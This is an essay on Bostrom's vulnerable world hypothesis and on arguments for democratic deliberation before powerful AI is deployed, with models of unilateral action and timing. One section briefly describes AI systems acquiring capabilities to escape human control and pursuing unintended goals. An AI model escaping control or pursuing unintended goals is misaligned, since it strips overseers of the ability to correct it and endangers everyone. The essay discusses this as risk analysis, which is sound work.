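# Black Ball Technologies and Democratic Deliberation over Transformative AI

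## The black ball hypothesis

A black ball technology is one that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*. He argued that nobody can be confident that no such technology exists, and that today's political institutions could not cope with one, though he did not claim to know of any. Societies have mostly invented technologies first and dealt with the harm later, as they did with leaded petrol and asbestos. That approach fails if the first harm is a catastrophe, in which case somebody has to decide beforehand whether to build the technology.

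Much of the current argument over who should decide concerns artificial intelligence. Transformative AI means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People disagree about whether and when a frontier model will become transformative.

In democratic deliberation, the people affected by a decision, or their representatives, weigh reasons and evidence as equals before deciding together. An opinion poll, by contrast, records views people already hold. In a citizens' assembly, for example, organizers draw residents by lot so that the group mirrors the population. Experts brief the members, who then discuss the question among themselves and make recommendations.

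### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Humanity has not yet drawn a black one, which he attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology. He uses "technology" in the broadest sense, so a black ball could be a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology as well as a machine.

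His main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In this scenario, Szilard discovers the method and sees that he must keep it secret. Telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would spread the secret, but few of them would stop without a reason. Meanwhile, as physics advances, the method comes within reach of any inventive student.

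Suppose further that Szilard persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the students who have lost their subject speculate about the reason. Some work it out, and some of those tell their friends to impress them. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret on principle. Spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists find it on their own. The government could try to restrict the ingredients, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the version Bostrom describes as optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the police execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

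Before people understood the physics, nothing guaranteed that atomic bombs would be difficult to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in one kilotonne of explosive yield, a little over four trillion joules, would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Experts also had poor intuitions about the bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well and had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that it would never go off.

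### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

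- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
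- *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was gone within a few years.

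Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold well below human extinction. He wants to know when the consequences of keeping the present order would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. He suggests that even someone who distrusts government surveillance would prefer a great deal more of it to the occasional destruction of a whole region. The threshold therefore already reflects a judgment about how much liberty people would trade for safety.

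A vulnerability can open and close. In the easy-nukes world, it opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause nuclear explosions, and it closes when protection against them becomes affordable or civilization loses the ability to cause them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

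### Four types of vulnerability

In a *Type-1* vulnerability ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks that most cities might well survive, although a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions with a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. AI might fit this type if a model gave amateurs the competence of a weapons specialist. The danger would be greatest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download,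 because the developer could not recall it.

In a *Type-2a ("safe first strike")* vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization, and their situation gives them an incentive to do it even if none of them are fanatics. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, with missile submarines especially hard to find, so neither side could expect to win by shooting first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, together with warheads so fragile that one explosion destroys others over a wide area. Whoever struck first would then escape most of the damage, and mutual fear could push both sides towards war. Competition between developers might make AI a technology of this type. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats an AI race as a source of catastrophe in its own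 right and compares the destructive potential of AI with that of nuclear weapons.

In a *Type-2b* vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and their combined actions are devastating. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, emissions might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No driver or factory owner in that world could cause the devastation alone. AI could produce the same pattern if thousands of firms and public agencies each handed a few more decisions to automated systems to save money, until people could no longer correct the result.

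In a *Type-0* case ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk, and its users devastate civilization by accident. In Bostrom's example, a particle physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have examined this possibility and found the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. In 1954, the scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute to the yield. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

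Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they sincerely judged that the benefits would outweigh the harms. If they went ahead because a rival might get there first, the case belongs under Type-2a, even though nobody wanted the disaster.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the phrase "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control. The system need not escape at that point. The trigger comes later, from a malfunction or from misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an accident would be a Type-0 case if the developers had deployed the system sincerely believing it was safe enough. If they had known of the risk and deployed the system to stay ahead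 of a competitor, the accident would be Type-2a, and more caution by one company would do little to prevent it.

AI plays a fairly small part in the 2019 article. Bostrom lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as a technology that might create a safe-first-strike problem. In one note he describes a race to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Another note covers advances in AI, drones and remote sensing that threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence. A third covers rulers whose AI police could suppress any revolt, which would remove one restraint on killing their own subjects. AI is also part of a remedy, since the surveillance system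 he describes relies on it.

### The arithmetic of access

Type-1 risk depends on how many people can use a technology and on what share of them would use it to destroy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would stop. Take exactly one in a million as the probability *p* that a given person would do it, and let *N* people have access. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that every one of them refrains is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one destructive user is therefore

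1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and for small *p* this is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*).

| People with access | Expected destructive users | Chance of at least one | Chance if the residual were half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% | about 5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If ten million people have access to such a technology, halving the share who would use it destructively barely changes the chance that at least one of them does. Cutting access to 100,000 people lowers that chance from near certainty to one in ten. If the whole world had access, there would be around 8,000 destructive users on average, so easy nukes would be devastating even though each bomb destroys only one city.

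The formula simplifies by assuming that people decide independently. Members of a violent sect decide together, and if destructive people cluster in this way, the chance of at least one attack is lower than the table shows for the same average, but the attackers come in groups. Copycats do not affect the chance of a first attack, but they increase the number that follow. The formula also gives everybody the same *p*, although early users of a new biological technique would be trained staff in particular laboratories, whom employers can screen. Finally, it has each person choose only once. Over the years, new people gain access and others change their minds, so the effective *N* grows.

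### Routes to stabilization

Because the hypothesis is conditional, a civilization could escape devastation by changing one of its conditions. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

He thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would end inventive activity nearly everywhere, and he thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Narrow restrictions make more sense to him. For example, laser isotope separation could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

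From this Bostrom derives differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can hold even if every possible invention will eventually be made, because the order still matters. A vaccine, for example, helps more if it comes before the pathogen. Scientists often object that someone else will do the dangerous work if they do not. Bostrom answers that a researcher who does not change the date of a discovery is wasting time and money anyway, and that a delay of even a month may be valuable. The strategy gains time, but extra time does not solve the problem if defence stays much harder than attack for the foreseeable future.

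Changing people's motives works differently for each type of black ball. It does little against easy nukes (Type-1), since in the worst cases a single remaining fanatic is enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate reflects uncertainty about how many destructive people a future black ball would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall within any of several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5 if it covers six.

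The prospects are somewhat better among a handful of states. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For the worse-global-warming type, Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of a person's income may be enough to tempt half of humanity into the damaging act. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the gain reached 2 per cent, that would help only where the gain fell between the two figures.

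Less ambitious measures have gaps. Censorship cannot prevent rediscovery, restrictions on materials fail when every household already has them, and deterrence does not stop people who are willing to die. Bostrom therefore turns to policing and global governance. A state with near-perfect policing could stop individuals from using a Type-1 technology, but the state itself could still start a nuclear war or refuse to limit its emissions. Some dangers would need both policing and global governance, because a single state that declined to monitor its citizens could become the place where someone releases a pathogen.

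Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads video and sound continuously, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station looks at the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Citizens may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He notes that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system could be misused.

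Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, though readers have often taken this vignette for a recommendation. The weight of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and other reasons may outweigh it. He writes that he will say little about the difficulties of such powers and almost nothing about their drawbacks, and he warns against reading this silence as a belief that the drawbacks are minor. Later he names several: despots could become immune to rebellion, intolerant majorities could impose their views on everyone, and a world government guided by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

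The argument is still awkward for anyone who cares about democracy. Bostrom acknowledges that, as far as the hypothesis goes, a single superpower that could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. Legitimacy may be desirable, but for reasons other than surviving a black ball.

He also argues against waiting for proof, because treaties take years to negotiate and surveillance systems take years to build, while a vulnerability could be used within days of its discovery. One answer is to build the surveillance system and leave it switched off, which he admits would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". Technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can see the data, might lower that risk, but he leaves open whether they would work in practice.

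### Objections and replies

The urn metaphor provides no evidence that the urn contains a black ball. Disaster looks inevitable because, if there is a black ball and the colours are fixed, people who keep drawing will eventually draw it. But the colours need not be fixed, since an earlier invention can make a later one harmless. Bostrom concedes much of this. He proposes a more realistic urn in which the balls have textures that hint at their colour, strings tie some of them together, and a crowd of prospectors grabs at them at once. He also says that the hypothesis does not imply doom.

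It is harder to say how much weight this possibility deserves. Nielsen uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. Nielsen shows that centuries of invention without a catastrophe are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Chance explores only a tiny part of what is physically possible, whereas a person who understands the physics can deliberately search for the dangerous part.

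He describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry, one of them can ignite the sand with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The burning magnesium then takes more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the surface. The inhabitants had never had such a disaster before they learned the chemistry that made it possible. The example weakens the argument that a black ball would have appeared on Earth by now, though it does not make one probable.

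Another objection is that defensive technology may keep pace with dangerous technology. Good vaccines and protective masks could make a deadly pathogen manageable without surveillance. Nielsen similarly observes that danger depends on circumstances as well as physics, since whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems of those exposed to it. Some optimists even argue that faster progress is safer because it shortens the time between the appearance of a danger and the development of a defense against it.

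However, an antidote that exists only as a design protects nobody. A defence may have to be in place everywhere and all the time, because an attack has to succeed only once, in one place. It must also be cheap enough for poor countries to buy. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little defence because safety is largely a public good, which also benefits people who pay nothing for it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for steering markets towards defensive technology, an approach he calls "d/acc". Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to do that, and suggests studying taxes on harmful side effects, including an AI danger tax.

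Part of this dispute is about definitions. A Type-1 vulnerability exists only where devastation is extremely likely under present institutions, so a pathogen that a cheap vaccine can stop is not one. The optimists are denying that such vulnerabilities will occur or last. They may well be right about some technologies, but showing this requires comparing attack and defence in each field.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world state with the powers of the High-tech Panopticon would be more dangerous than the inventions it was supposed to control. States have killed their own citizens in enormous numbers, and a government whose mission requires it to hold power indefinitely would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any invention that might strengthen a rival. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. He adds that a government able to solve a problem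 may lack the will to do so. Governments pay for farm subsidies they know are wasteful, for example, because the recipients are well organized.

Tabarrok sometimes treats Bostrom's analysis as a policy programme, and defenders of the article have complained about this. The complaint doesn't affect his main objection, which is that the Panopticon would fail even if preventing catastrophe were the only thing that mattered. Bostrom's best answer is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a crueller one that frightened governments would throw together after the first attack. This is possible, but much depends on who inherits the system. His safeguard against abuse is "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent bodies give permission, and he says that whether this would work in practice needs further study.

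A stronger reply is to propose partial measures that require no world government. Bostrom himself suggests starting with measures such as background checks in certain laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of a machine that anyone can own. Tabarrok accepts that modest international oversight of particular technologies could reduce risk. These measures reduce the number of people with access, which is the most important factor in the calculation above, but they would not stop a technology made from household materials.

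In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object on different grounds, arguing that a small group of scholars should not define catastrophic risk for everyone. Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold is an example, since he stipulated it and justified it by what he thought people would reasonably accept in exchange for safety. A member of a persecuted minority, who has more to fear from a police state than most people, might choose a different threshold.

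The origin of an idea has no bearing on its truth, so the complaint does not refute the hypothesis. Whether a pathogen can kill a billion people is a question for biologists, and a vote would not change the answer. But specialists have no special authority over where to set the threshold, how much liberty to give up, or which risks to run for which benefits. The complaint therefore weakens the case for letting the hypothesis's proponents decide what to do about it.

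### When the public cannot hear the reasons

A wider group can decide well only if it knows what it is deciding about. Bostrom points out that in the easy-nukes story, the government could not explain its ban on nuclear physics in any detail without creating an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Voters would have to accept the closure of university departments without being told the reason, and better institutions would not remove this difficulty.

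Secrecy has its own dangers. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The author, Howard Morland, argued that when a few experts can declare a subject off limits, the nuclear establishment escapes scrutiny. Bostrom worries more generally that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it defends harsh measures with secret evidence. Open discussion can backfire too. When scientists debated whether to publish certain studies of bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Nielsen suspects something similar happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what are now leading companies.

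The difficulty is worst for Type-1 technologies, especially when merely knowing that something is possible shows a competent person where to look. Citizens can debate climate policy or an arms race in full, since knowing that emissions accumulate or that a rival might strike first gives nobody a new weapon. For a hidden risk of the strangelet type, there may be nothing to conceal because nobody has noticed it.

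A government could brief a citizens' assembly in secret, but each member would be another person who might leak the information. The formula for destructive users also applies to leaks. If each of 100 members had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent. Even if nobody leaked it, people outside the assembly would have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

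## Arguments for deciding together before powerful AI is deployed

The possibility of black balls is a reason to decide early, but it does not settle who should decide. Democratic deliberation therefore needs separate support. Five common arguments for it appeal to consent, the correction of errors, learning before an irreversible step, the better judgment of diverse groups, and uncertainty about values. Some of these arguments support caution more than they support democracy.

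### Three separate decisions

People who call for democratic control of AI may mean control over whether to develop a system, whether to deploy it once it exists, or how it should behave in use.

A vote against deployment comes too late if the danger begins when the system exists, since a thief could copy its trained parameters or the system could escape during testing. A vote on how the system should behave comes even later. Citizens might help write the rules for how a chatbot discusses abortion but never have a say in whether the company should train a more powerful successor. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a summary of a talk by Claudia Chwalisz, similarly complains that when AI companies consult the public, the companies still set the agenda and key questions are often excluded.

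The three decisions also concern different groups of people. Two countries can have chatbots that follow different rules about political speech without harming each other. But if a system could kill people everywhere, no country can opt out of another's decision to build it.

### Consent

1. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious risk.
2. Deploying a powerful AI system would expose almost everyone to serious risk, including people who never use it.
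3. Therefore almost everyone should have a say before anybody deploys such a system.

Most people accept something like the first premise in medicine. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation succeeds. But people impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, and if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive. So the premise is plausible only for serious risks, and "a say" has to mean a share in the decision rather than an individual veto. This makes the argument weaker than its name suggests, because someone who votes against a system and loses has taken part in the decision but has not consented to the risk.

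Being affected by a decision also doesn't always give a person a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a woman with four suitors, none of whom is entitled to vote on her choice even though it will change all their lives. Her choice is about her own life, though, which isn't true of a company that risks other people's lives by deploying a dangerous system.

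Developers who think the danger is negligible will reject the second premise. The dispute is then about the size of the risk, and a company that profits from deployment is badly placed to settle that question for everyone else.

A related argument concerns authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates alignment, which is about whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which is about "by what right" somebody sets those objectives. Its main example is social media. Platforms gave people far more opportunity to speak and organize, but the public still questioned why a few firms should control what others could see. Some platforms responded with written rules, appeals and court-like boards. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should hold the power.

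He uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, meaning that the people subject to a power believe it is rightful. People can believe this even of a bad government. His argument therefore implies that AI companies will meet resistance if they govern without public authorization, but it does not prove that they would be wronging anyone, which the consent argument has to show.

A practical objection is that no existing electorate includes everyone affected. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an American AI system endangered everyone equally, about 96 per cent of those at risk would have no vote in an American decision about it. Children and future generations have no vote anywhere. In a 2007 article, the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that who is affected also depends on which option the voters choose, yet they have to know who may vote before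 they choose. He concluded that the principle that everyone affected should have a vote, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

The usual reply is that an incomplete electorate is still better than a company board. A national legislature represents many more of the people at risk, and its members have to defend their decisions in public. A global assembly chosen by lot, which some campaigners propose, would include a wider range of people. This reply is fair, but voters in one country could knowingly accept a danger because they expect most of the profits and only a small part of the harm. A national vote might therefore approve a system that a world vote would reject.

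### Error correction and the unilateralist's curse

1. Even well-meaning people misjudge new technologies.
2. If any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them.
3. Therefore they should decide together.

The second premise describes the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

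Suppose that a technology's true value is −1, meaning that the world would be better off without it, and that five judges assess it independently. Each sees the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A judge approves if the result is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five correctly refuse is 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent. If one approval is enough, the technology goes ahead in 58 per cent of cases. Under majority rule, it goes ahead only if at least three judges make the same mistake, which happens in 3 per cent of cases.

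The rule creates a bias towards approval because the highest of five estimates determines the outcome, even though none of the judges is selfish or biased. Adding judges increases this bias, and with ten, the harmful technology goes ahead 82 per cent of the time.

Giving every judge a veto produces the opposite error. If the true value is +1, a single pessimist can block a useful technology, which happens 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

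| Approvals needed from five judges | Harmful technology (−1) goes ahead | Useful technology (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority rule looks best here if the two errors are equally harmful, but for dangerous technologies they may not be. Suppose that harmful and useful proposals are equally common, and that −1 and +1 measure only how easily the judges can tell them apart. Requiring four approvals is then better than a simple majority if the harmful technology does more than about five times as much damage as losing the useful one. If it does more than about 150 times as much, unanimity is the best of these rules. A black ball would easily exceed that level, but a rule strict enough to stop black balls would also stop many good inventions that look similar beforehand.

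The calculation also assumes that the judges err independently. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often use the same tests, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If all five judges make identical errors, the harmful technology goes ahead 16 per cent of the time under every rule in the table. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the figures are about 41 per cent when one approval is enough and 11 per cent under majority rule. Shared errors therefore make unilateral action somewhat safer and majority rule considerably less safe.

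Correcting these errors does not require democracy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could avoid the curse by letting its tallest member decide, since height is unrelated to optimism. In the example, this would cut the error rate from 58 to 16 per cent. Cautious actors could also raise their own standards. If four actors start from the same modest expectations, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 1 (in the same units as before). A pact between five AI companies might therefore be enough, if they kept it.

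The case for extending a vote beyond the people able to build a technology is that they are an unrepresentative group. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people who might have built it may be unable to because they judged the project harmful and stopped working on it. A vote among those who carried on would leave out these sceptics. This applies to frontier AI, because anyone who thinks building it is a mistake has a reason not to found or join a frontier company.

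The main historical objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those officials would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have benefited humanity overall, but they suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards independent action was useful. They also suggest that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their concession as a reason to reject their principle.

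Society can accept many failed experiments for the sake of a few great successes only if it survives the failures, and it may not survive a black ball.

### Learning before an irreversible step

1. Nobody yet knows how much harm powerful AI will do.
2. Society will learn more about this with time.
3. Some sectors will be unable to stop using AI even if it proves harmful.
4. Therefore society should adopt it gradually.

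Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) turn this argument into an economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but there is a probability μ that it will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ. Each sector using the new technology then has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, so more capable AI does more harm when it goes wrong.

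A planner who cares about everyone's output has to compare the gain from switching a sector now with the loss from being unable to switch back later. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, she should switch a sector when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and δ is the sector's damage per unit of quality. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μλη is the current rate at which a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss the sector would then suffer, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new one.

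Waiting helps because the probability that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one. In the numerical example, this probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The example also assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Only about 3 per cent of sectors should be using the new technology after 20 years, and 29 per cent after 30.

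If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. This counterintuitive result comes from the last term in the bracket. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, lasting damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, and at 3.8 per cent growth this rises to 500 times. The benefits grow too, but a planner who waits a few years keeps nearly all of them.

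Private firms would adopt the new technology faster than the planner, because they ignore some of the damage they do to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from AI disinformation that harms democracy. They show that governments could correct this with a different tax for each sector, or improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more is known. The argument shows why firms should not decide alone, but a well-informed official could carry out the policy without asking the public.

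The 40-year figure should not carry much weight. Part of the delay arises because the two technologies start out equally good in the example, so switching brings no gain at first. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that the right values for their parameters are very uncertain. They measure harm as lost output, so the economy survives the disaster they model.

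Most importantly, they assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, harm can appear only through use, and wider use makes it more likely to appear. Suppose that the benefit of full adoption is 1 in each period, the possible damage is 4, and the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If adoption reveals the truth and can be reversed, she should accept a probability of up to 39 per cent, because she would bear the damage only once.

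Much of the caution returns if people can't reverse what they adopt in the first period. With the same numbers, full adoption is then best only when the probability of harm is below about 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the planner should begin at roughly two-thirds of full scale. So the case for waiting depends on whether people can study the harm safely without widespread use, and on whether they can withdraw the system if it goes wrong. They could withdraw biased hiring software, for example, but not an open-weight model that helps people make pathogens.

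In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock add that AI may move from breakthrough to widespread use much faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time between the two stages. They want governments to build regulatory capacity now, before it is clear which rules they will need.

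Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this would favour small trials, access through the developer's servers, and contracts that let a hospital or ministry return to its old procedures. Such measures help with gradual harm but not with a black ball. Years of safe experience with weak systems may also be poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

### The cost of delay

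Delay also costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds and everyone afterwards has the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as

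(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. By this test, a risk of up to 97 per cent is acceptable. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. His basic model does not discount later years of life. In that model, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Reaching that level takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, and about eight months from 20 per cent. Below 19 per cent, waiting loses more years of life than it saves. When he adds discounting, aversion to risk and other considerations, he finds that long delays are best only in a fairly narrow range of cases.

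In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system becomes available for study. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more sudden afterwards. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments could build oppressive systems to enforce it. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

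Anyone who supports delay has to accept that people may die because of it. About 31 million people would die during six months of deliberation, although only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented count against delay. But the main political problem, which the comparison with surgery leaves out, is that the developer of a superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, many of whom would refuse, while a heart patient decides only whether to risk his own.

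The sum of life-years also does not show how gains and losses are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula would justify killing 96 per cent of humanity to give the survivors 1,400 years each. Few people would accept that, which suggests they care about more than total years of life. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

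Bostrom also notes that the best date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that their stated preferences may not follow this pattern, since people also care about their grandchildren and the world after their death. Haggstrom, for example, has more to gain from speed at 58 than most younger people, yet in *Full speed ahead* he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. A model can show what each group stands to gain, but somebody still has to choose between the groups, and democratic institutions exist to settle such conflicts.

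### Whether diverse groups judge better

1. People who think differently notice different problems and solutions.
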